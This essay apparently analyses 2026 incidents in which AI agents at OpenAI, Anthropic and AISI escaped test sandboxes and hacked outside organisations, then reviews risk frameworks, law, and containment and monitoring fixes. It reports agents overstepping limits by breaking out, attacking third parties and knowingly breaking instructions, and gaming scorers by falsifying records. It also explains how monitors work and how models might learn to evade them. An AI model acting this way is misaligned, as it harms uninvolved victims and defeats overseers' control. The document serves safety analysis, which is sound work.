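Companies also pay well to learn of such flaws. In 2024 Google launched kvmCTF, a competition to attack its virtual machine software, and offered $250,000 for a full escape from a virtual machine and $20,000 for an attack that only disabled the host. Microsoft has offered up to $250,000 for flaws in its own hypervisor. These rewards are only a rough measure of harm, because they partly reflect how hard the flaws are to find and what criminals or governments might pay for them.

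Scope has been hard to apply in practice. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VMware as of 07/12/2025* (2025) records a flaw that the manufacturer marked as a change of scope. NIST's reviewers did not, because they could not identify a security boundary that an attacker would cross. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) lists Scope as removed. The newer version scores harm to the flawed system separately from harm to other systems, so damage beyond a boundary still counts in its own right.

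A high CVSS score also does not show that a risk is unacceptable. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* emphasises that CVSS measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. A critical flaw on a machine that no attacker can reach may not matter much. CVSS also scores flaws in software, so the connection left open in Irregular's tests would have had no score. Existing practice supports the claim that an escape is serious, but the claim that escapes are likely needs a separate argument.

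### The argument

The case for calling the risk unacceptable has five premises:

1. Capable agents sometimes cross the boundaries that their operators set.
2. Operators cannot rely on any single barrier to stop them.
3. Developers run agents so many times that even a rare event becomes likely.
4. Operators may not notice an escape for days or months.
5. Some of the losses fall on outsiders who never agreed to the risk, and some are irreversible.

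If all five hold, the risk is too high for a developer to accept without reducing it further. This conclusion depends on how the developer works, so a developer can make it false by changing its practices.

### Agents without their usual safeguards

The incidents of 2026 leave little doubt that capable agents sometimes cross boundaries, but critics can object that most of these agents ran without the safeguards that customers' agents have. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, restoring the instructions and software from its products cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also ran records of the Hugging Face attack through its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions before an agent takes them. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested.

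Anthropic similarly found that the filters on its released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked its three main incidents, and that the automatic checks in Claude Code would have blocked two of them. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

This is a good reason not to conclude from the incidents that every customer's agent is about to attack a third party. It is a much weaker excuse for the developers, who switched the safeguards off themselves and so couldn't count on them for protection during the test. Anthropic says that switching them off is safe only if the test is properly contained.

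OpenAI's agents also escaped their sandboxes during tasks that weren't about hacking. In one case they were training a small language model, and in another they were trying to identify the author of a blog post. A filter that screens tasks for cyberattacks would not be expected to reject either one.

### Would ordinary security have been enough?

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, Ross McKerchar argues that these events reveal more about containment than about a new kind of attacker. The Claude models got into real systems through weak passwords, an exposed debug page and reused credentials. Controls that stop a human from using these methods also stop an agent, so in his view Anthropic's disclosure does not change the advice to defenders.

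He is largely right about the tests at Irregular, where closing one connection would have prevented the attacks. Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most such incidents, though it warns that this may stop being true as models improve. His argument fits OpenAI's case less well because the agents there exploited flaws that nobody knew about, although a shared login and an unpatched kernel also helped them.

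Even where the objection is correct, it makes the risk harder to defend. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, a risk in the middle region is tolerable only when it is as low as reasonably practicable. If a developer could have prevented a break-in by checking whether a cable or a setting was in the right position, the risk had not been reduced that far.

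The victims' poor security doesn't excuse the developer either. A company that leaves a weak password on its website has been careless, but it did not agree to take part in a test, and the tester can't make every website on the internet secure. McKerchar himself advises readers to assume that an autonomous agent can reach the whole internet until they have shown that their containment prevents it.

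OpenAI now says that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". This is easy to accept, and containment can still work if it combines several barriers. If two barriers each fail once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. OpenAI's premise is a reason against relying on one barrier, as Anthropic largely did at Irregular.

### Rare events in large numbers of runs

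A small chance of trouble in each run can add up to a large chance over a whole testing programme, as in the example of a thousand agents sharing one package server. If *p* is the chance per run and *n* is the number of independent runs:

probability of at least one event = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Anthropic's July review found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs. At that rate, the chance of at least one break-in is about 35% over 10,000 runs and 50% over about 16,300. Irregular's assignments usually involve thousands of simulations within two or three days, so a busy tester could reach 16,300 runs in a few weeks.

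The rate was far higher in AISI's July exercise, where models took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. At that average rate, the chance of at least one such run passes 50% by the ninth run. The rate also differed greatly between models.

| Where the rate comes from | Runs with an event | Runs needed for a better-than-even chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's July review | 6 of 141,006 | About 16,300 |
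| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 24 |
| AISI, all seven models | 10 of 122 | 9 |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 3 |

AISI's overall rate is more than 1,900 times Anthropic's, mainly because the two organisations counted different things. AISI counted any unsanctioned action, including those that did little harm, by agents that had deliberately been given internet access. Anthropic counted break-ins at outside organisations, across all runs in which Claude could have got online. Neither figure measures how often an agent breaks through a working barrier.

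Six events are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. Even if the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 64,000 to one in 11,000. The chance of a break-in over 10,000 runs would then be between 14% and 60%. Irregular's figure of fewer than one incident in 10,000 advanced simulations is hard to check without the total number of incidents.

By the same formula, a hundredfold reduction in Anthropic's rate would raise the number of runs needed for an even chance from 16,300 to about 1.6 million. That would be a large gain for a laboratory that runs a few thousand tests, but a smaller one for a company that gives agents work on the scale of Anthropic's wider search, which covered 481 million transcripts. The calculation is only an illustration, because OpenAI measured its hundredfold improvement on a different model and a different test.

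A developer could instead start from the risk it is willing to take. To keep the chance of any event in 100,000 runs down to 1%, it would need a rate of about one in 10 million per run. It could hardly prove that rate by experience, because 95% confidence would require about 30 million runs without an event. The developer therefore needs evidence from how the containment was built, as well as a clean record.

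### Why the runs are not independent

All these figures assume that runs are independent, which is false. Four of Anthropic's six break-ins were at the same company and had the same cause, a scenario that used the company's name on a network with an open connection. Any other run of that scenario could have led to a break-in the same way.

Suppose a tester sends out batches of 10,000 runs, and one batch in 20 has an open connection. In an open batch, each run has a chance of one in 1,175 of ending in a break-in. In a closed batch, the chance is zero. The average over all runs is then one in 23,500, the same as in Anthropic's review, but the pattern is very different:

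| | If the runs are independent | If the cause is shared |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a batch has any break-in | 35% | 5% |
| Average number of break-ins in a batch that has any | 1.2 | 8.5 |

The 35% is therefore a poor forecast for any particular batch. With a shared cause, most batches pass without trouble and a few go badly wrong. A tester who has seen ten clean batches may have learned only that the connection was closed for those ten. But checking the connection once before a batch starts could remove nearly all the risk, which the simple formula does not show.

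Each of Irregular's customers might also have judged its own runs low-risk, without knowing that other customers were using the same faulty environment.

Agents can also affect one another. At OpenAI and AISI, later agents used accounts, files or methods that earlier ones had left behind, so one agent's success made the next more likely. NIST warns more generally that the worst case for a single system normally sets an upper limit on the harm, but that this limit may fail when the same risk materialises repeatedly or several risks materialise together. Finding that the likely damage from one run is minor therefore doesn't establish the risk of running a thousand more.

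The AISI result has a similar limitation. Its nine Mythos 5 runs involved one model attempting one type of challenge, sometimes with the same faulty prompt. Another laboratory couldn't use them to predict how many runs it would complete before having trouble.

### Months without anyone noticing

AISI took three days to notice its agents' activity, OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic took between three and seven months to find its four incidents. While a fault goes unnoticed, testers keep using the faulty environment. If a tester launches 5,000 runs every three days, a connection that stays open for three months affects about 150,000 runs.

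Delay also harms the victims, who won't know to replace a stolen password. And it makes the risk look smaller than it is, because undiscovered escapes aren't counted. Anthropic's first review, for example, missed the January incident.

This premise is the most likely of the five to go out of date. OpenAI's monitoring took about 12 minutes to raise an alert during the September escape, although stopping the run took hours. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the kind of behaviour seen in its incidents. If such results hold up in real tests, the argument will have to rest more on the damage an agent can do in minutes. Hours were enough for serious damage at Hugging Face.

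### Limited harm, and the people who bore it

The harm in 2026 was small by the standards regulators apply to explosions and train crashes. Anthropic calls its incidents serious but narrow in scope, because in each run a single agent kept to its assigned exercise, did not coordinate with others and never tried to hide what it had done. No agent is known to have stolen its developer's weights.

That is a fair reply to anyone who calls 2026 a catastrophe, but the developers' precautions did little to limit the harm. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published ran mainly on security vendors' machines built to examine malware, and a volunteer rejected the code that another agent tried to insert into an open-source project. Neither the vendors nor the volunteer worked for the people running the tests.

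HSE tells assessors not to take an absence of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, though it adds that a persistent absence may mean something if people have searched thoroughly. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts was thorough by most standards, and it found nothing worse than the four known incidents. This offers some reassurance about how Claude has behaved so far, but it is weaker evidence about the next model, which may be able to do things that Claude could not.

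The people who bore the losses had also gained nothing from the tests that caused them. An oil rig worker is paid to accept danger and can ask about the precautions, but a company whose name happened to match a fictional one had no such choice. HSE sets a stricter limit for the public because of this difference, and that limit would apply even if the average loss were small.

Public expectations can make a society stricter about a danger than the average risk alone would justify. In 1993, four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, on England's south coast. The government then began licensing companies that offer such activities, although deaths had been rare and regulators normally reserve licensing for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants. HSE attributes the decision to the very high standard of care that the public expects from organisations that take young people on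 adventures. AI developers could face a similar reaction to an escape that hurts somebody, whatever the average risk. The example also suggests that calling a risk "unacceptable" partly describes what a society will tolerate.

### What stricter confinement costs

Testers have a serious reason for leaving some connections open. Real attackers use the internet, and Irregular argues that a simulated attack without it is less realistic and may not show what criminals could do with the model. AISI gave its agents open access for the same reason. If a sealed test makes a dangerous model look harmless, the developer may release it to millions of people, and the harm could be far greater than anything an escaped test agent did in 2026.

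In its framework, HSE notes that reducing one risk often increases another, and asks decision-makers to compare the two. Counting only escapes would leave out the harm that realistic testing prevents.

But the need for realism does not justify every sandbox opening in 2026. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, so it evidently did not think those tests needed it. An escape can also ruin the measurement that the opening was supposed to improve. OpenAI wanted to learn whether its agents could exploit particular software flaws, but many of the agents instead spent days trying to work out how to fool the scorer. Testers can also choose from many levels of partial internet access, depending on what the test requires.

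When a benefit justifies some risk, HSE expects people to keep checking that it still does. AISI admits that, after judging the trade-off acceptable for earlier models, it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The original decision may well have been reasonable, but it stopped being so when the models changed. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default.

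Confinement also costs money and time. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The company also paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. HSE's approach can deliberately favour safety by requiring a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. OpenAI evidently considered the extra computing acceptable, though its damaged reputation may also have influenced the decision.

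### Does the argument need a catastrophe?

Some critics accept that agents can break into websites but think claims that AI systems could escape human control are speculation. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* partly supports them: the abilities agents have shown appear to fall well short of what they would need to keep even a minimal rogue deployment running against a determined effort to shut it down.

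HSE warns that planning for the worst case can mean planning for an unrealistic scenario, which alarms the public and wastes money. But it also says that under great uncertainty, decision-makers may have to give more weight to how bad an outcome would be than to how likely it is. NIST similarly notes that an organisation may tolerate less risk when its assumptions rest on little credible information. These principles are compatible if a speculative disaster can justify extra caution but is not enough by itself to decide the matter.

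Even if no AI system ever copies itself or escapes human control, developers had to reduce the risk before continuing, because their agents broke into strangers' systems. These break-ins often went unnoticed for days or months, and several used openings that known precautions would have closed. The possibility of catastrophe may matter more in arguments for other conclusions.

The break-ins of 2026 do not show that developers should give up such tests altogether. HSE rules out an activity when the risk stays too high after every feasible reduction, and developers had not yet tried many of the available reductions. Anyone who wants a permanent ban has to argue either that no practical containment will work or that the worst outcomes are so bad that even a very small chance of them is too much, and the break-ins do not establish either claim.

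### OpenAI's thresholds

A company usually decides for itself how much risk to take. That works well when the company would bear any loss, but less well when an escaped agent may damage somebody else's systems. Even so, AI developers have written most of the existing rules on how much risk they may accept.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Its definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage or losses, from a single incident. HSE's rule for industrial sites also starts at 50 deaths but includes a frequency limit. OpenAI says it considers the scale and probability of harm, allows safety margins and makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. It publishes no probability above which the risk of such an incident is unacceptable, so outsiders can't easily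 tell whether the company has kept to its standard.

The document does have a cautious rule for uncertain cases. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. If the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model.

But the framework applies mainly to models that the company has released. It covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks from models that get around oversight. The July attack came mostly from a model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the damage was far below 50 deaths or, on any published account, $1 billion. A company could follow a framework like this and still let its agents break into other people's computers.

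OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, for models that reach its "Critical" threshold. A model reaches this threshold for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same description for its top tier of cyberattack risk.

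The wording leaves room for dispute over whether the July agents had already crossed this threshold. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that agents had found new flaws and could "successfully attack hardened production environments", with no human directing them. That is close to the second description. But the threshold refers to what one model can do, and hundreds of agents took part in July. They also started with login details that somebody had left in public, and breaking into one company does not show that a model could break into many critical systems. The case that they crossed the threshold is reasonable but not conclusive, largely because nobody has said exactly what counts as "hardened" or "novel".

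In August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a later model it had not yet released, might meet the "Critical" threshold. According to SecurityWeek, this finding and the Hugging Face attack led to the pauses in training. The threshold had an effect, but OpenAI wrote it, tested the model against it and decided how to respond to the result.

### California and the European Union

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law's definition of that risk covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, including those in which a model evades its developer's control. The law does not set an acceptable probability for such incidents, so each developer chooses its own.

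Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. Most of the events of 2026 do not fit the definition well. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The behavior of OpenAI's agents may fit this category, because they falsified records to deceive a scorer and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not deception. But a lawyer could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor, or that the episode did not show a greater risk of catastrophe.

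European law gives the authorities more power. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign the code still propose which risks they will accept, but they must define them in advance and justify their choice, and a regulator can challenge it. The Next Web reported that since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

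The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Opening an investigation would not mean the Commission had found that either company broke the law.

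The companies may have a defence in the Act, which does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption puts the escapes outside the Commission's powers. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that attacks a live website is acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. Nobody intended these agents to leave the simulation, so the escapes do not clearly meet that definition.

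The defence would also be weaker for a model that was already on sale. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July attack without its usual safeguards, is a version of a commercial product, although the research model that did most of the damage was not.

If the exemption covers these tests, the AI Act will not apply at the stage when agents run with the fewest safeguards, and developers will largely decide how much risk strangers should bear. Victims could still rely on ordinary hacking and negligence laws, but usually only after an agent had broken into their systems.

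## The security practices that follow

Hacking and negligence laws mostly help victims after the damage is done, so preventing the next escape is up to the people who run the agents. The incidents of 2026 showed them fairly specifically what to fix. Few of the fixes are new to computer security, and the companies already used some of them to protect their products but not in their tests.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes its safeguards as defence in depth, meaning several independent protections, so that if one fails the others still work. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists four kinds: the model's own training, isolation, filters that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring with someone ready to respond. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because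 it does not think training alone can yet prevent harm. This is sensible, since a model under development may not have finished its safety training.

### Internet access as the exception

AISI's agents had open internet access in July because its cyber tests included it by default. AISI already controlled the network closely in all its other tests, so the agents best equipped to attack strangers had the loosest restrictions. Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, and finer controls limit what the agent can do with it. These restrictions remove some of the realism that AISI wanted.

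Anthropic set out rules for outside testers on 31 August 2026. By default, a hacking test has no internet access, and its only outside connection is to the model. The keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they could reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its permitted scope. This is a better condition for granting access than realism, because nearly any hacking test would be more realistic online.

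OpenAI tightened its rules in stages. In August, its plan still allowed some lower-risk research to fetch live web pages, case by case, through a central service of the kind that agents had abused in May. After the September escape, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported on 23 October that the company would no longer let its most capable models go online during training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the replacement as "an offline world". Agents still have to learn to search and browse, so they presumably now practise on stored or imitated pages that somebody has to build and keep up to date.

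### Virtual machines and two network layers

After tracing the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents on 20 July, OpenAI moved its research sandboxes into small virtual machines and at first blocked all their outbound access. The permanent design in OpenAI's technical report adds two separate layers of network control, one at each sandbox and one around the whole cluster of machines. Neither an agent nor a service it has taken over should be able to change its own boundary or open a new path out.

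The second layer helps only if it does not make the same exceptions as the first. In July, an agent blocked by OpenAI's network rules got out through the package store, which those rules allowed it to contact. If both layers trust the same server, an agent that takes over that server gets past both.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In mid-August, a significant number of training and testing jobs for Astra, OpenAI's next major model, were still waiting to move to the new environment. OpenAI reasonably moved safety research first, but this gave staff doing other work the strongest incentive to hurry the move.

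Anthropic had begun a similar effort in April, after deciding that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default and made internal services verify each other's identity. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams paused most new features. None of these changes covered Irregular's test environments, which the Claude models escaped. After the incidents, Anthropic also moved its own high-risk hacking tests to stronger sandboxes.

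### Removing what the agents share

OpenAI repaired its package store twice in July, and only the second repair lasted. After the first, on 5 and 6 July, agents were online again within two days. After 20 July, OpenAI removed the store from the research sandboxes, so the agents could no longer reach it. Unlike the first repair, this did not depend on OpenAI finding every flaw the agents could use.

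This makes research less convenient, because if an agent cannot fetch packages during a task, somebody has to predict what the task will require. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining shared services, so some will still need the scrutiny that the package store should have had.

Both companies also cut back standing access, which is permission that a person or program holds all the time rather than only for a particular job. Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. This leaves fewer logins for an agent to steal, though an agent that steals one can still use it.

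### Tasks that an agent can finish

If a task has no permitted solution, an agent that keeps trying can succeed only by forbidden means. Almost all the tasks OpenAI's agents discussed on their message board were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved. Anthropic now tells testers to confirm that each challenge can be solved in principle, and AISI is adding checks that the intended solution works.

Confirming that every task is possible is hard in a test meant to find the limit of what models can do, because a task that every model has failed so far may still be possible. The test needs such tasks to detect a more capable model. Designers can prove that a task is possible by solving it themselves, but this takes expert time, and may take a lot of it for the hardest software flaws.

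Training presents the same problem on a much larger scale. OpenAI says unstable equipment and subtle misconfigurations make it hard to ensure that an agent can solve every training task as intended. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks as broken, misconfigured or open to cheating, and put those back only after repairs. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in use longer.

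Anthropic trained a model on 80 of these faulty tasks to see how they would affect its behaviour. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's released models went nearly as far. The experiment is good evidence that faulty tasks can produce dangerous behaviour, but not of how much they contributed to the real incidents, because Anthropic deliberately chose bad tasks and another AI model simulated everything the agent interacted with.

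### Limits written as instructions

Stating an agent's limits takes only a few sentences. Anthropic wants every prompt to give instructions that name the targets, the permitted actions and the parts of the network that are off limits. The prompts at Irregular had described the environment, and the description was wrong. An instruction not to use the internet still applies even if someone has left the connection open.

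An agent may forget an instruction during a long run. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder to Mythos 5 lost much of its effect within three turns. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well over long sessions, and says that training its long-running model to remember them kept it within its limits for longer. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had clear instructions, and some wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking them. A written scope therefore doesn't prevent an agent from exceeding it, but it does give a monitor something definite to check the agent's actions against, which is why Anthropic asks testers to supply it to the monitor.

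### Attacking the boundary first

Anthropic requires testers to verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. Checking for internet access from inside the sandbox takes almost no effort and would have revealed the open connection at Irregular before any Claude model found it.

Finding unknown flaws takes more effort. Anthropic tells testers to have the model under test examine the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape. The model is told to stop and report if it succeeds, people supervise it closely, and the trial runs without internet access. Ideally the sandbox sits inside a second one, so that an agent that escapes is still confined. Anthropic recommends testing at length, because the real evaluation may involve thousands of runs, and a few quick attempts could easily miss a flaw that one of those runs would find.

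OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its new training environment. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated. Agents had done the same three things in July, but this time the models were testing the environment for OpenAI, which could then strengthen it. The results also make it hard to rely on a virtual machine as the last barrier. If a later test finds nothing, the model may have missed a flaw that its successor will find. OpenAI now runs such tests continuously.

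### Holding contractors to the same standard

After the break-ins at Irregular, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to these practices. Anthropic also follows them and has resumed outside hacking tests on these terms. Customers who use a released model with its normal safeguards are exempt.

The check before each run matters more than a commitment, because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory of a meeting. A commitment would not have been enough at Irregular, where the two companies understood their arrangement differently and didn't realise it. But contractors' assignments at Irregular often last only two or three days, and a thorough attempt to break the sandbox could take up much of that time. Developers that want careful testing will probably have to allow longer for it and pay more.

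### Watching traffic, actions and reasoning

During a run, monitors can watch an agent's network traffic, its actions and the reasoning it writes before acting. Traffic is the easiest to judge in a sealed test, where any outside contact is a fault. Actions are harder to judge in a hacking test, because the agent is expected to attack. The reasoning may reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, but it can also be misleading. Anthropic asks outside testers to watch all three.

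Anthropic built a classifier for its own tests that detects when a model is aggressively probing its environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly online. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In July, AISI noticed its agents' activity only through general security monitoring. It is now introducing monitoring that can also flag or block actions during a run.

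If training lowers a model's score whenever a monitor raises an alarm, the model may learn to avoid alarms while still misbehaving. Anthropic therefore modified its classifier before using it in training. Earlier in the year, the company had discovered that some training runs were accidentally scoring the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it was considering. It has since added technical protections against this.

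OpenAI's monitoring system works in stages to limit the cost. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the short piece of text it produces at each step. If they find something suspicious, they pass it to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions across the whole run. This wider review matters because each step can look acceptable by itself, as with OpenAI's long-running model. A related monitor for staff who use such models can pause a session and alert the user, but the user, who is the person who most wants the work finished, may then let it continue.

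OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. A spokesperson said customers would not be charged for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The company did not reveal how much of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot work out how much computing power monitoring uses overall.

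OpenAI now monitors a larger share of its models' activity. Before July, it focused its monitoring on models that its staff were using and on its most advanced training runs, and it did not monitor every run that used tools. In August, it required monitoring for all tool-using training and tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, according to 日本時事新聞, it was monitoring everything its most capable models produced in research and internal use.

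### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

An alert is of little use if nobody stops the run, as OpenAI discovered after 27 June. Its monitoring system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of identifying a concern. Under a rule introduced in August, the system pages the safety, security and research teams for the most serious alerts, which involve a likely breach of a critical boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

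The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue a run. The staff on call in June saw no need to stop the run, but under the rule they would have needed proof that it was safe to continue. The drawback is that some harmless experiments will stop while people investigate, and even a short interruption to a large training run can waste a lot of expensive computing.

In September, the rule should have paused the run roughly half an hour after a person began investigating, but the run continued for about two hours beyond that. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* described the automatic stop as a kill switch that failed.

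### Thirty-five seconds to halt a model

OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping research runs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects to every job in which a model produces output on the research machines, and it halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into an experiment.

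The delay exists because those servers briefly store the result of each permission check before checking again. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If the central system fails, the models stop producing output. This is the safer way to fail, but one fault could interrupt a lot of legitimate research.

The pace of Mythos 5's package attack gives a rough idea of what the change is worth. That run took nearly 1,900 actions over somewhere between 10 and 34 hours. At that pace, an agent takes:

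- at most two actions in 35 seconds
- about 140 to 475 actions in two and a half hours

A large group of agents can take many actions in even 35 seconds. OpenAI has set 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem, and at the same pace a group of that size would take between about 5,400 and 18,500 actions before the halt took effect.

The 35 seconds also begin only when a person or an automatic rule triggers the halt. In September, most of the delay came between the alert and the halt, so a reliable central stop would have helped a lot. In the Irregular tests, however, nobody knew there was anything to stop. Halting a model also does not remove what it has left behind. Anthropic's research model installed a remote-control script on a stranger's machine, and the script would have stayed there after the model stopped.

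### What the pauses accomplished

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its most capable models on research machines wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack and of models derived from it.

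Astra led to further restrictions. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, the company disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards.

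These measures did not prevent the September escape. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it looked for the cause and added blocks at two independent layers. This second pause was shorter than the August pause but covered evaluation as well as training.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also stopped its higher-risk training tasks for several weeks. Most training had resumed by 31 August, though some tasks were still waiting for human review or a better classifier. AISI cut off its staff's access to the most capable models on the day it discovered its incident.

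A pause prevents escapes only while it lasts, so the conditions for restarting matter more than its length. On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with their most capable models. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard an "aspirational north star" and concedes that AI is harder to analyse, because each new level of ability can bring unexpected behaviour. Even so, it is a better basis for restarting than a fixed date.

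### Evidence, victims and outside investigators

Someone has to review the transcript after a run. Anthropic had generally reviewed only samples of its test transcripts, and its incidents went unnoticed for months. It has since searched its old transcripts on a very large scale, and AISI is auditing its past tests for similar behaviour. AI models do most of this reading, so the work mainly requires computing power, plus staff time to check what the models flag.

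Preserving evidence can help identify victims. OpenAI's investigators saved files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage, and credentials found among those files led OpenAI to contact Hugging Face. If they had deleted the files to clean up, they might have lost the link to the company.

However, containment can hinder an investigation. Locking away the research model made sense after it had attacked another company, but doing so stopped the outside investigators from rerunning the model. A developer could keep such a model contained and still let investigators run it inside a sealed environment, though this would take time and require some trust that the environment would contain the model.

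Notification should go beyond the direct victims. OpenAI told JFrog about the first flaw in its package store on 6 July, the day after discovering the takeover, so that JFrog could work on a fix for its other customers. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there and to notify the users the agents had contacted.

Public disclosure still depends largely on the developer. OpenAI's policy is to investigate any failed safeguard, even one that caused no harm, and to disclose it where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles disagreements. OpenAI has used this process to disclose that a model in training got past the access controls of a government statistics website. Anthropic is setting up a regular process with its own criteria. Both processes are improvements on an occasional blog post, but each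 company still decides whether to disclose incidents that could embarrass it.

Outside investigators are a partial remedy, and their terms matter. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and a limited set of questions. Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for at least eight weeks. Anthropic says METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that employees may share confidential information with it. These terms are considerably better, although employees still have to be willing to talk.

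### How the three responses differ

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI adopted many of the same practices, but each put the most effort into whatever had failed in its own case.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | None while training its most capable models | None by default in hacking tests | Staff must justify it |
| Isolation | Virtual machines and two network layers | Stronger sandboxes for high-risk tests | Finer network controls around its tests |
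| Test tasks | Has identified impossible tasks as a cause | Testers must confirm that a solution exists | Checks that the intended route works |
| Stopping a run | Central halt within 35 seconds of a decision | Classifier blocks the action and ends the task | Live monitoring can flag or block actions |
| Outside review | METR and Redwood Research, six days | METR, at least eight weeks | METR review planned |

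OpenAI's barriers had failed and its June alarm had not stopped anything, so it rebuilt the barriers and its way of stopping a run. Anthropic's models had gone through a contractor's open connection, and its most detailed rules are for contractors. AISI had not supervised the access it granted, and it now restricts and monitors that access.

Anthropic and OpenAI can also change how they train their models. AISI tests models that other organisations have built, so it has to assume that the next one may behave worse than the last. Its conclusion that containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect its limits makes sense for a tester, but it would be a good rule for the developers too.

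### Would the new alarms have worked?

OpenAI says its present monitoring of models' reasoning would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, because a day would have been ample time to stop the tests. But agents first got online through the rebuilt package store about three days before the breach, so the alarm could still have come as late as two days after they reached the internet.

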